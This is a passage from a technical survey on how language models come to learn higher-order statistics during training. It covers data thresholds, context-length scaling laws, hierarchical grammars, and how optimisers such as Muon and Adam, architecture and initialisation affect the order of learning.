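The number of examples needed also depends on the step size. Each example moves the weights partly at random. With steps of size δ/d, the random part of α reaches about √n·δ/d after n steps, which exceeds the starting overlap once n is larger than d/δ². A longer search therefore needs smaller steps. A δ of about 1/ln d is small enough for u, and the search takes about d ln²d steps, while v needs a δ of about 1/d and takes about d³ steps.

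Bardone and Goldt proved that these estimates are nearly exact. At d = 100, d ln²d is about 2,100 examples and d³ is a million. The guarantee of success for v requires d³ ln²d examples, or about 21 million. These figures leave out constants that the theory does not supply.

Bardone and colleagues derived the same rule for a simple diffusion model. Their exponent k is the lowest order at which the data differ from plain noise in a way that the network's loss and activation function can use. Online gradient descent needs roughly d^(k−1) examples. The table compares this with d^(k/2), the number of examples that theory suggests a better algorithm with a practical running time would need. It uses d = 100 and omits logarithmic factors.

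| Lowest order that reveals the direction | Online gradient descent | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The fourth-order direction needs more data under either method, but the search uses most of the million examples. The powers in the first column match those in the previous section, where a product of four inputs took about d³ steps to learn by itself.

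### How linked hidden variables shorten the wait

Two hidden variables generate each example in the second class. One sets how far the example lies along u, and the other is +1 or −1 and sets which of the two points along v it falls near. So far, these variables have been independent. Suppose instead that the second is the sign of the first, so that examples on the positive side of u also fall on the positive side of v. The growth of α_v then gains a term proportional to α_u:

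$$\dot\alpha_v \approx c\,\alpha_u + c'\alpha_v^3.$$

As the neuron aligns with u, it now also moves towards v at a similar pace, and about d ln²d examples are enough for both. At d = 100, the number of examples needed to learn v falls from at least a million to about 2,100. The correlation between the variables can be small, as long as it is positive and does not shrink as d grows. The proof also requires the two overlaps to start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs, though Bardone and Goldt did not see this problem in wide two-layer networks.

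Linking the variables puts some information about v into the covariances, so the network might be learning v from pairwise statistics alone. To check this, Bardone and Goldt trained a network with 512 neurons at d = 128 and also tested it on Gaussian data with the same averages and covariances. With linked variables, its losses on the two kinds of data separated after about 10,000 steps, compared with over a million when the variables were independent. Because the two kinds of data have the same pairwise statistics, the separation must come from higher-order ones. The pairwise information therefore helps the network learn the higher-order pattern sooner.

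Real images behave more like the linked case. A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so d³ is about a billion and d² about a million. Yet the diffusion model described earlier began to benefit from higher-order statistics after roughly 1,000 steps. Bardone and colleagues acknowledge that even the d² rate would not fully explain such a quick change, and suggest that the theory overestimates the data needed when it isolates higher-order statistics completely. The calculations also concern continuous inputs with one or two special directions, so the exponents can't be taken as forecasts for text.

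### Usable context grows with the amount of data

For text, Cagnetta and colleagues turned the comparison between signal and noise into a prediction about context length. Their matrix C(n) holds the same covariances as the bigram part of the first gradient, P(i, j) − P(i)P(j), but for tokens n positions apart. Its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. The argument has four steps:

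1. The strongest correlation falls with distance as n^(−β).
2. Estimating C(n) from P tokens adds random errors of order 1/√P, so the correlation stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than a constant times 1/√P.
3. Solving for n gives the longest usable context,

$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

4. If a model makes good use of every token within that distance, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at n*. This entropy approaches its limit H_∞ as n^(−γ), so the loss L follows

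$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Both exponents on the right are properties of the text. When correlation falls slowly (small β), distant tokens become usable sooner, and when entropy falls quickly (large γ), each extension of the context is more valuable.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured the exponents on TinyStories and WikiText-103. They then trained GPT-2-style transformers on increasing amounts of each dataset and measured how fast the loss fell. The ranges for the observed exponent are 95% confidence intervals.

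| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, fall in correlation | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, fall in entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Growth in usable context from ten times the data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Predicted loss exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed exponent, five smallest dataset sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed exponent, more dataset sizes | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 sizes) |

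The predictions are close, even though the formula has no parameters fitted to the slope. For TinyStories, however, the observed exponent drifts downwards as larger datasets are added to the fit, and with 12 dataset sizes its interval barely overlaps the predicted one. Some drift is expected once the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length.

A more detailed test uses the separate loss L_n for predictions from n previous tokens. On TinyStories, extending the context from 4 tokens to 16 should multiply the data threshold by 4^(2β), or about 11.5, and the loss by 4^(−γ), or about 0.64. Multiplying each L_n by n^γ and dividing the amount of training data P by n^(2β) should therefore make the curves for all n overlap. They did on both datasets, and for TinyStories the overlap became visibly worse when β moved outside its measured range. The exception was a LLaMA-style model,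 whose curves overlapped best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, although its overall slope still agreed with the prediction.

The measurements of γ depend more on the models than those of β do. Counting long contexts directly would take far too much text, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the entropies from the losses of the models trained on the most data. Different architectures, including Mamba and a lookup method based on counting, gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, however, the central estimate comes from only the first three context lengths.

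Even the largest datasets in these experiments let models use only a few tens of tokens of context, so the formula has not been tested on contexts of thousands of tokens. The survey *Context Scaling* (2026) describes separate work that uses the entropy of text to reach the related conclusion that the volume of training data limits the best context length.

### A threshold for distance, based on pairs

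The threshold depends only on correlations between two tokens at distance n, so it predicts when a distant token becomes usable but not when a model learns to combine that token with others. The conditional entropy in step 4, however, includes interactions of every order within the context. To connect the two, the theory assumes that once pairwise correlations are detectable out to a given distance, the model soon learns to use all the other predictive information in the tokens within that distance.

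Cagnetta and colleagues tested this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Using only models trained on at least ten times the threshold amount of data, they found that each L_n approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, which supports the assumption at short range. They estimated each limit by finding the value that made its curve as straight as possible on a logarithmic plot, so the individual exponents are less certain than the general result.

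The assumption would fail for the XOR text, where every entry of C(n) is zero and no amount of data would cross the threshold. The formula can work for real language only if most of the language's useful higher-order structure comes with pairwise correlations at similar distances. The threshold is also not a strict limit for every network. Cagnetta and colleagues note that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, can do better than the threshold on some artificial hierarchical data.

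### From separate models to steps of one run

Each point on these loss curves comes from a different model, trained on its own amount of text with its own tuned settings. The curves show what models can learn from more data, not the order in which a single model learns things during training.

The threshold also applies within a single run if the run never repeats its text. After t steps with B tokens each, the model has seen P = tB tokens, and its weights cannot reflect correlations that those tokens are too few to distinguish from noise. With the TinyStories exponent, the usable context could grow at most 3.7-fold between steps 100 and 1,000. A small learning rate or a plateau in training can keep the model well below this limit, and a mid-run checkpoint has not had the final reduction in learning rate that a finished model usually gets.

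When training repeats a fixed dataset, the data threshold still limits what the model can eventually learn, but it no longer determines when the model learns it. The model has seen all the data by the end of the first pass, so any learning stages in later passes must come from the optimisation.

### How pairs of tokens reveal a hidden symbol

Artificial grammars show how a model could go from learning correlations among a few tokens to learning much longer dependencies. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, generated sequences from a tree of hidden symbols. The symbol at the top turns into a pair of symbols, each of those turns into another pair, and so on down to the visible tokens at the lowest level. Each level has v possible symbols. Each hidden symbol can turn into any of m equally likely pairs, which are chosen at random when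 the grammar is created, and no two symbols share a pair.

The correlation between two tokens depends on how far up the tree their nearest shared ancestor is. Tokens from the same pair have the strongest correlation, and each further level divides it by m. Setting the correlation equal to the sampling noise gives the number of sequences needed to detect it across ℓ levels:

$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1 - m/v}.$$

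One grammar in the experiments had v = 32, m = 8 and three levels, so each sequence had eight tokens. The model predicted the last token. The table gives the thresholds from the formula and upper bounds on the loss of the best predictor at each stage.

| Levels of the tree in use | Earlier tokens in use | Sequences needed | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 5 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 3.1 bits |
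| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 1.6 bits |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 0.8 bits |

Simple n-gram counting would need much more data because it has to see every possible block of tokens, and this grammar has about 67 million different eight-token blocks. With a fourth level, there would be about 10^15 different 16-token blocks, but by the formula, a learner that recovers the hidden symbols would need only about 90 million sequences.

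English agreement gives a rough idea of how this works. The phrases "my sister" and "the plumber" are followed by "is" more often than "are", while "my sisters" and "the plumbers" favour "are". A learner that sorted phrases by what tends to follow them would discover the singular and plural categories without being told about either. In the artificial grammar, the procedure is as follows:

1. Measure how each pair of neighbouring tokens correlates with the token to be predicted. This is a three-token statistic.
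2. Group the pairs that have the same correlations. Once the hidden symbol is known, the rest of the sequence does not depend on which of its m pairs appeared, so all m pairs have identical correlations with the predicted token.
3. Replace each pair with a label for its group. The label stands for the hidden symbol.
4. Repeat the procedure with pairs of labels, which cover four tokens, and then with pairs of those.

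Using a pair in step 1 instead of a single token weakens the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it requires the same amount of data. Step 3 makes longer contexts manageable because a symbol two levels up can produce 512 four-token strings but only eight pairs of labels. The labels also correlate more strongly with the predicted token than the individual tokens beneath them do, because they combine the evidence from all the interchangeable versions.

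A dependency among many tokens can thus become a chain of dependencies among a few labels. As with the linked hidden variables, a low-order correlation helps the network learn a higher-order pattern. This requires rules that produce such correlations. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, point out that learning becomes virtually impossible in high dimensions when the rules are designed to remove the relevant correlations instead of being chosen at random.

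### Testing the thresholds on networks and on text

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on different numbers of sequences from this grammar. As the number of sequences grew, the loss fell in steps, close to the predicted dataset sizes and loss levels. Models that could see only the nearest few tokens followed the same curve at first but stopped improving at the step for their context length.

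Cagnetta and Wyart looked for the hidden symbols directly by training convolutional networks on a four-level grammar and changing the input in two ways. They either replaced a hidden symbol with another, or kept the symbol and replaced the tokens beneath it with others it could have produced. With little training data, the networks' internal vectors responded to both changes. Near each predicted threshold, vectors in the deeper layers stopped responding to the second change but still responded to the first, as they should if they represent the symbol rather than its particular tokens. There is still no proof that gradient descent follows the grouping procedure, and the learning curves varied noticeably between architectures.

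The same study tested a simpler consequence of the theory on individual characters in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia. For Shakespeare, correlations fell with distance with an exponent β of about 1.4, so doubling the context should take about seven times as much data. Models with short contexts stopped improving at the dataset sizes predicted from this exponent. The test supports the link between distance and the amount of data needed, but does not show that the models recovered hidden symbols from real text.

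### Learning the tree within a single run

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) followed single models through training on a similar grammar, with 16 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of four. For comparison, they created filtered versions of the grammar in which the tree keeps its normal structure only within blocks of two, four or eight tokens, and the blocks are connected only through the top symbol. For each version, they computed the best prediction possible from the correlations that remain, using belief propagation, an exact method for calculating probabilities on a tree.

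The predictions of a transformer trained on unfiltered sequences to fill in masked tokens first came closest to the calculations with the shortest blocks, then to those with longer blocks, and finally to the exact answer for the full tree. Its accuracy also rose in clear steps. Correlations in this grammar do not fall with distance in abrupt steps, as they do in Cagnetta and Wyart's, so learning can happen in stages without such steps in the correlations.

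The transformer took about 1,000 passes through a fixed dataset to approach the best possible accuracy. All the correlations were in the data from the first pass, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the long delay. Weaker correlations may have produced weaker gradients, in which case a correlation's strength would affect how quickly it is learned even when there is enough data to detect it.

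In both grammars the tree has a fixed shape, so tokens are grouped by position in the same way in every sequence. Parley and colleagues removed this advantage by letting each hidden symbol turn into either two or three symbols. The same three tokens can then form one unit, or a pair next to an unrelated token. They described a procedure for identifying the symbol at the top of the tree, which groups tokens based on how adjacent pairs and triples correlate with that symbol. The data it needs grows as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size, and experiments with convolutional networks and transformers agreed with this prediction.

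*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses the same kind of grammar for predicting the last token of a sentence. The grammar has three levels with eight symbols each, and a quarter of all possible pairs and triples are grammatical. Parley calculated the loss at each stage from the grammar and compared it with the loss of GPT-2-style transformers on 27-token sentences in which every symbol splits into three.

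The first two stages both rely on the last two visible tokens. Let v be the vocabulary size and f the fraction of combinations that are grammatical. If the model knows that the final three tokens form a triple, about vf tokens can complete it, which gives a loss of about ln(vf). If it cannot tell whether the sentence ends in a triple or a pair, there are two sets of candidates. Allowing for overlap between them, the loss is about

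$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2.$$

For this grammar, the formulas give 1 bit when the model has the relevant information and 1.75 bits when it doesn't. The exact averages are somewhat higher because the formulas are approximations for large vf, and vf is only 2 here.

Parley trained linear probes on the transformer's internal vectors to see when those vectors encoded particular hidden symbols. The table shows which symbol became readable at each stage and the training step of the checkpoint Parley examined.

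| What the prediction uses | Newly readable hidden symbol | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Last two tokens, without knowing how the sentence divides | None | 1,024 |
| Last two tokens, as part of a triple | The triple just before the final one | 16,384 |
| Last eight tokens | The triple before that | 262,144 |
| All 26 visible tokens | The first nine tokens | 2,097,152 |

The second row shows how a local pattern can help the model determine how tokens are grouped. A group of three tokens may look like a triple by accident, but two such groups in a row at the end of a sentence are rarely both accidental. Once the model recognizes the earlier triple, it can treat the final tokens as a triple too, and its loss drops even though it still predicts from the same two tokens. The model can therefore use the hidden symbol to interpret nearby context before it can use the symbol to draw on a longer context.

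These stages occur in a single run that uses new sentences at every step, so the number of steps also measures how much data the transformer has seen. Parley predicts the height of each plateau but not its length, and leaves open how much data each stage needs. The transformer may have needed more examples before the correlations could be distinguished from noise, or it may already have had enough examples and been slow to learn from them.

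## What changes with the optimiser, the architecture and the starting weights

Changing the optimiser, the architecture or the starting weights can help to separate theories that make the same predictions about ordinary training. If models learn low-order interactions first because of gradient descent, attention or small starting weights, changing whichever is responsible should alter the order. The order should stay the same if it comes from the training text.

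### What Muon does to an update

Most of the derivations so far assume plain gradient descent, which developers of large language models rarely use. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists 28 high-scoring language models and finds that every developer who disclosed a pretraining optimiser used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole by averaging its recent gradients, splitting the average into rank-one pieces, and setting the singular value of every piece to 1. In practice, Muon approximates this with a short iterative calculation.

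Suppose the gradient of a small matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix} = 4\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Gradient descent moves four times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon sets both sizes to 1, so it moves equally far in each. Sign descent, a common simplification of Adam, keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. All four entries are positive, so its update is a matrix of ones, which moves the weights in the first direction but not the second.

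### Why Muon removes the one-at-a-time order

In the linear network with an embedding matrix and an output matrix, a direction of strength s has weights v and w. Under gradient flow, v grows at the rate w(s − vw), so the network learns one direction at a time, starting with the strongest.

The quantities w(s − vw) for the different directions are the singular values of the gradient matrix, provided the weights already line up with those directions. Muon sets all of them to 1. Without momentum, and in the limit of small steps, each direction then follows

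$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{dw}{dt} = 1 \quad\text{until}\quad vw = s.$$

If both weights start near zero, they both equal t at time t, so their product is t² and reaches its target s at time √s. Every direction grows at the same rate, so the weakest direction, which has the smallest s, is learned first.

The three-token example with "the", "tick" and "tock" had a unigram direction of strength 0.217 and a bigram direction of strength 0.060. The table shows when each direction is half learned. The times can be compared only within a row, because the two methods use different units.

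| Method | Unigram direction | Bigram direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, starting from 0.001 | 12.4 | 34.0 |
| Simplified Muon | 0.33 | 0.17 |

By the time simplified Muon has finished learning the bigram direction, it has learned only 28% of the unigram direction, so this model has no stage where it predicts plain word frequencies. Theories that rely on strength or saddles therefore predict that Muon will weaken the usual learning order. The data threshold should not change, because it depends on the text, not the optimiser.

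Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) reported the equal growth rates in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. They also trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. Colour dominated the strongest directions in the images, while the digits' shapes lay in weaker ones. Networks trained with Muon got better at digits with the wrong colour early in training, while those trained with a sign-based method or gradient descent with momentum took much longer.

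Frequency matters less under Muon too. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a single matrix that stores one correct answer for each query, much like a bigram table with one possible next token per row. Under gradient descent, the loss on an item after t steps is roughly 1/(pt), where p is its frequency, so an item 100 times rarer has about 100 times the loss. Under simplified Muon, the loss falls exponentially at almost the same rate for every item.

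### Muon in attention models

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, extended the derivation to the linear-attention model described earlier, in which gradient descent learns one head at a time. For a direction with variance λ and starting weight ε, the times needed with long inputs are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2\,\varepsilon}\ \text{ under gradient flow,}\qquad \lambda^{-1/3}\ \text{ under simplified Muon.}$$

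Under Muon, halving the variance lengthens the time by 26% instead of quadrupling it. Making the starting weights ten times smaller lengthens the gradient-flow plateau tenfold but has no effect under Muon, where training does not stall near the saddles.

The proof assumes that each head starts aligned with a different direction. Gradient descent brings small weights into this alignment on its own, but Muon does not. In simulations without this assumption, all the heads still grew together under Muon. With 20 heads and two directions to learn, gradient descent activated only as many heads as were needed, while Muon activated all 20.

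Other optimisers can make the order less pronounced without removing it. Gangavarapu and colleagues analysed sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes a small step uphill on the loss before computing the gradient for each update. Under their assumptions, this does not move the linear-attention model's stationary points, but the model learns the directions at more similar rates.

### What the practical experiments test

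Dragutinović and colleagues also tested ordinary Muon on a convolutional network. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. At first the network relied on the digit alone, and it began to use the pixel earlier with Muon than with gradient descent. Making the pixel brighter reversed gradient descent's advantage on images without the pixel, so that Muon did better on them. This fits the view that gradient descent favours whichever pattern is stronger in the data, even when that pattern is not the useful one.

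A second experiment showed a possible benefit of learning in sequence. A linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, with one shared layer between them, and the same simple rule linked every input to every output. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations. The network learned the rule for all 49 when trained with gradient descent, but memorized the 14 training combinations when trained with a simplified version of Muon. Gradient descent learns a pathway sooner if it serves many combinations, because that pathway receives a larger gradient. Muon removes this advantage.

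The third experiment trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences that cycle through the numbers 1 to 8 with a fixed skip. A skip of 3, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. The training skips were 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with gradient descent predicted sequences with a skip of −2, which was left out of training, almost as well as those with a skip of 2, but models trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW did not.

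This result is weak evidence about interaction order. Every sequence repeats after eight numbers, so a model could solve the task for any skip by copying the number eight places back, which is a pairwise rule. The advantage of gradient descent vanished when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to the cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added feed-forward layers, and language models normally have all three. Adding feed-forward layers also removed the plateaus under gradient descent.

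### Adam and the missing comparison

Adam might be expected to remove the order too when each weight belongs to a single direction, as in a linear network with diagonal matrices. Dragutinović and colleagues note that in such a network sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, follows exactly the same path as simplified Muon. In an ordinary network, each weight takes part in many directions, and the strongest one tends to decide the sign of its gradient, as in the two-by-two example. Sign descent can then neglect weak directions even more than gradient descent does. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that sign descent matches Muon only if the weights are first rewritten in terms of the right directions, which nobody knows in advance.

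In these measurements, networks trained with Adam still learn low-order interactions first. EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam, and its checkpoints match unigram statistics before bigram statistics. The transformers that paused at the unigram and bigram solutions for in-context counting were also trained with Adam. Belrose and colleagues trained most of their image networks with AdamW, but they also trained a RegNet with stochastic gradient descent, using momentum and no warm-up. It too went through an early phase of sensitivity to low-order statistics. The RegNet also had a different architecture from the other networks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser.

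No published study appears to have compared n-gram stages under gradient descent, Adam and Muon. Work on Muon in language models has measured other things. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports that under both Adam and Muon, the singular values of the weights change quickly at first and then settle, but does not connect this to n-grams. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares final losses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, prove results about a model that learns its output weights before its attention weights, but they impose that order by training the two in separate phases.

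A comparison would have to specify which matrices Muon trains. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers often apply Muon only to the hidden layers and train the embedding and output layers with Adam. The unigram and bigram parts of the first gradient act mainly on those layers. If the linear-network account is right, the usual form of Muon should make the later stages less distinct but leave the step from unigrams to bigrams largely intact. Applying Muon to every matrix should make that first step less distinct too.

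The comparison should also match models by loss instead of by training step. In *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026), a model with 1.34 billion weights reached a validation loss of 3.22 after a billion tokens with Muon, compared with 6.22 using gradient descent with momentum. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* found that well-tuned gradient descent can be competitive when batches are small.

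*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam-type methods settle on too low a probability for rare tokens, even in a model that learns only word frequencies. Each appearance of a rare token produces a large gradient, and these methods shrink the resulting update by dividing by the recent gradient size. At a common setting, the bias becomes substantial for tokens rarer than about 1 in 80,000 with a batch size of 4,096 tokens, but only for those rarer than 1 in 40 million with Pythia's batch size of 2 million. In a small-batch comparison, an Adam-trained model could therefore look less like a unigram predictor for reasons unrelated to the order of learning.

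### Models without attention

Michaelov and colleagues found that Mamba and RWKV models go through the n-gram stages in the same order as transformers trained on the same text. LSTMs, an older architecture, also followed this order. An explanation that applies only to attention is therefore incomplete, but most of the theories contain a more general part that could still apply to these other architectures.

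| Explanation | Part that does not need attention | Part that does |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics first | The whole argument | None |
| First gradients | Word frequencies and word pairs in the output layer's first update | Slow growth of the query-key matrices |
| Interactions built up by layers | Additive patterns helping products of tokens to grow | The limit on order set by the number of factored attention layers |
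| Plateaus | Cancelling errors, and saddles created by products of weights | Heads that copy earlier tokens, and learning one head at a time |
| Amount of data | The threshold at which a correlation stands out from noise | None |

The architectures also differ in how they treat distance. Mamba and RWKV mix each token directly with its recent neighbours and tend to let older information fade. A transformer with nearly uniform attention gives the previous token about the same weight as one fifty positions back. Yet the three designs made very similar predictions at the same training steps. If a built-in preference for nearby tokens produced the bigram stage, transformers should have reached it noticeably later. The more likely causes are things the models share, such as the text, the token embeddings and the softmax output.

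The comparison doesn't rule out a role for attention, which could delay three-way interactions in transformers while some other product of weights delays them in Mamba. N-gram measurements would not distinguish the two mechanisms. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small and briefly trained, so they are better evidence about the early stages of training than about later ones.

### Starting weights at ordinary sizes

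The one-at-a-time order in the derivations depends on small starting weights. In the three-token example, if both directions started at 0.03 instead of 0.001, the bigram direction would already be half learned before training began, and the unigram direction would reach the halfway point only at time 4.2.

Ordinary transformers do not start close to zero in this sense. Their starting weights typically have a standard deviation of 0.02, which is enough for a random 1,024 by 1,024 matrix to lengthen some vectors by a factor of nearly 1.3. The theories of saddle-to-saddle learning therefore don't strictly apply to these models.

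The account based on first gradients depends less on this condition. It mainly requires the model's first predictions to be close to uniform. After normalisation, a final vector with 1,024 entries has a length of 32, so weights of this size give each logit a standard deviation of about 0.64. That typically changes a token's odds by less than a factor of two, whereas the frequencies of real words differ by factors of thousands. The first update to the output layer therefore still moves predictions towards word frequencies. But because the random hidden layers already mix tokens, the update is not strictly limited to pairs, unlike when all weights start at zero.

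Pythia and the pretrained ResNet18 used by Refinetti and colleagues both went through the stages in order without tiny starting weights, which suggests that the order does not depend on them. A direct test would be to train the same language model from several starting scales and compare the n-gram stages across runs.

### A longer warm-up

The step-size schedule is another possible cause. Pythia's step size rises steadily over the first 1,430 steps. The temporary rise in the model's loss on unigram and bigram text ends near step 1,024, close to the end of this warm-up.

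However, Belrose and colleagues retrained the models with 14 million and 70 million weights using a warm-up of 14,300 steps, and the curves kept their overall shape. The end of the warm-up is therefore unlikely to cause the turn.

The theories based on gradient flow predict this result, because smaller steps should slow the model's progress without changing its path. They also suggest how much. During a linear warm-up, the sum of the step sizes grows with the square of the number of steps. With a warm-up ten times as long, reaching the same sum takes √10, or about 3.2, times as many steps, which would move the turn from step 1,024 to about step 3,200. A similar shape does not confirm that delay, so measuring the timing in both sets of models would be a stricter test.

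## Where the theories miss the stages of real pretraining

The theories explain small networks and artificial data better than full-scale pretraining. Real loss curves have no visible steps, topic affects predictions earlier than a strict n-gram sequence would allow, and models get worse at simple text before they improve again. An artificial grammar in which broad categories come before narrow ones is also difficult for the theories to explain. No theory predicts the training step at which any stage of a real run will occur.

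### Smooth curves made of small steps

If a network moves from one near-stationary point to the next, its loss curve should look like a staircase. The three-layer factored network and the models that counted n-grams within their input had such curves. But GPT-Neo's loss on children's stories fell without a plateau, and the loss of large models falls so regularly that researchers describe it with power laws.

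One reply is that text contains a huge number of patterns, each with its own step, and that these steps add up to a smooth curve. Suppose a network learns pattern k all at once at time k, which lowers the loss by 1/k². The loss left to remove after time t is then the sum of 1/k² over all later patterns, which is close to 1/t. Around time 100, each step removes only about 1% of what is left, so the remaining loss looks like a smooth power law.

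Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for such steps in real text. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. At successive checkpoints they recorded the loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation set, and they fitted each token's history with an S-shaped curve:

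$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{after}} + \Delta\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda(t-\tau))\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here τ is the learning time (the middle of the drop), Δ is the size of the drop, and λ is its sharpness. A token's loss typically stayed near one level, dropped over a limited stretch of training, and settled near a lower one. In the examples the researchers compared across random seeds, the same token's loss dropped at about the same time in each run.

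The drops had about the same average shape whether they came early or late. Their timing varied far more. Learning times roughly followed a power law, with many early ones and progressively fewer late ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues then replaced every token's drop with the same average drop, placed at that token's learning time. The result closely matched the rate at which the real loss fell. In a much smaller model, with four combinations of training data and tokenizer, the same reconstruction explained at least 95% of the variation in that rate.

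So a smooth average can hide many separate drops, but these may not be the drops that the theories describe. Each fit allows for one main drop, whereas a token such as "York" should become easier at least twice, first when the model learns how common it is and again when it learns that it often follows "New". The theories also predict the level before a drop, such as the loss of a bigram predictor, but the fits leave that level free. Most of the drops probably also come too late, since Pythia finished its unigram and bigram stages within about 2 billion tokens, which would be less than 1% of this run.

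### What dependency length measures

Wang, Yang and colleagues also compared learning times with dependency length, which they define as the shortest context that recovers 90% of the model's full-context performance on a token. The average learning time rose steadily with dependency length and was highest for tokens that need more than 256 tokens of context.

They interpret this as a shift from short, low-order patterns to long-range, higher-order ones, but the measure captures only distance. The earlier link between "dragon" and "fire" has a dependency length of about fifty but an interaction order of two, while the XOR rule has a length of two and an order of three. Rare tokens were also learned later, and the study reports the two trends separately, so rarity could explain part of the trend with length.

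In a more controlled synthetic experiment from the same paper, an eight-layer transformer learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23. The expressions came in ten levels of length, all equally common in training. The loss started out nearly the same at almost every length and fell close to zero once the model could solve an example. Learning any length would therefore reduce the loss by about the same amount, yet the model learned the short expressions first and was still much worse at the longest ones late in training.

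Strength in bits can't explain that order. But longer expressions contain more tokens and have many more variants, so their delay could come from interaction order, context size or the amount of data needed.

The experiment also showed that hard examples can be useless until later in training. The researchers resumed training from three checkpoints for 10,000 steps, with wrong answers in 5% of the examples. Progress hardly changed when they put the wrong answers in examples that the model never learned in the original run. When they gave extra weight to examples that the model had learned soon after the checkpoint in the original run, it reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. A network near a saddle should behave this way, because complex patterns have almost no gradient there until the network has learned simpler ones.

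### Topic before word order

An n-gram table with a short window can't capture the effect of topic, such as a story about a lake making "fish" more likely twenty words later. If models learned strictly in order of context length, they would learn links like this only after the short n-grams.

Michaelov and colleagues found signs of them much sooner. Besides n-gram probabilities, they measured contextual similarity, or how close a word is in meaning to the words before it. They calculated this as the cosine between the word's fastText vector and the average vector of its context. fastText builds each word's vector from the words that tend to surround it. The predictions of all the models correlated with this measure after the first 10 to 100 training steps. The two Pythia models that Wang, Mallinar and colleagues probed came closest to the unigram distribution later, at steps 128 and 256.

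Similarity could just reflect word frequency, because rare words tend to have poorer vectors. Similarities from one set of fastText vectors correlated with log-frequency at nearly 0.7, and those from another set at about 0.35. The raw correlations between similarity and the models' predictions also peaked at different times for the two sets.

The regression described earlier removed most of this difference. Similarity still contributed separately, and its contribution grew along with the unigram contribution during the first phase of training. But the regression has no bigram term, so an apparent effect of topic could come from a link between neighbouring words, such as "hot" and "coffee".

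In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) found a related pattern using BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model gets the pair right if it assigns that sentence the higher probability. They counted two models as similar if the models' scores on the 67 sets were correlated, meaning that both tended to score higher on the same kinds of grammar.

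One study compared checkpoints of a four-layer GPT-2 with n-gram predictors and with two altered versions of the same network. One, a bag-of-words model, had no position vectors and replaced attention with a plain average over all earlier words. The other averaged only the last five words. Early in training, GPT-2 was more similar to both altered networks than to any n-gram predictor. Later this reversed, which suggests that the identity of earlier words matters before their order does.

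Some of the early similarity may come from the shared design, since the study also found that neural language models have biases that 5-gram tables lack. But the shared design wouldn't explain the reversal.

### Can distant pairs explain both results?

Pairwise statistics over long distances explain most of this. The context mapping that Im and colleagues derived is a statistic of this kind, and it affects the weights from the second training step. Contextual similarity has nearly the same form. If w is the vector for the predicted word and c₁ to cₙ are the vectors for its context,

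$$w \cdot \bar c = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot c_j.$$

Apart from the division by vector lengths in the cosine, similarity is a sum of terms that each involve the predicted word and one context word, so its interaction order is two.

The bag-of-words network also resembles an ordinary transformer whose attention is still uniform, since both average the earlier tokens evenly. In a standard GPT-2 design, skip connections carry the current token forward separately, so even the altered network can tell it from the earlier ones.

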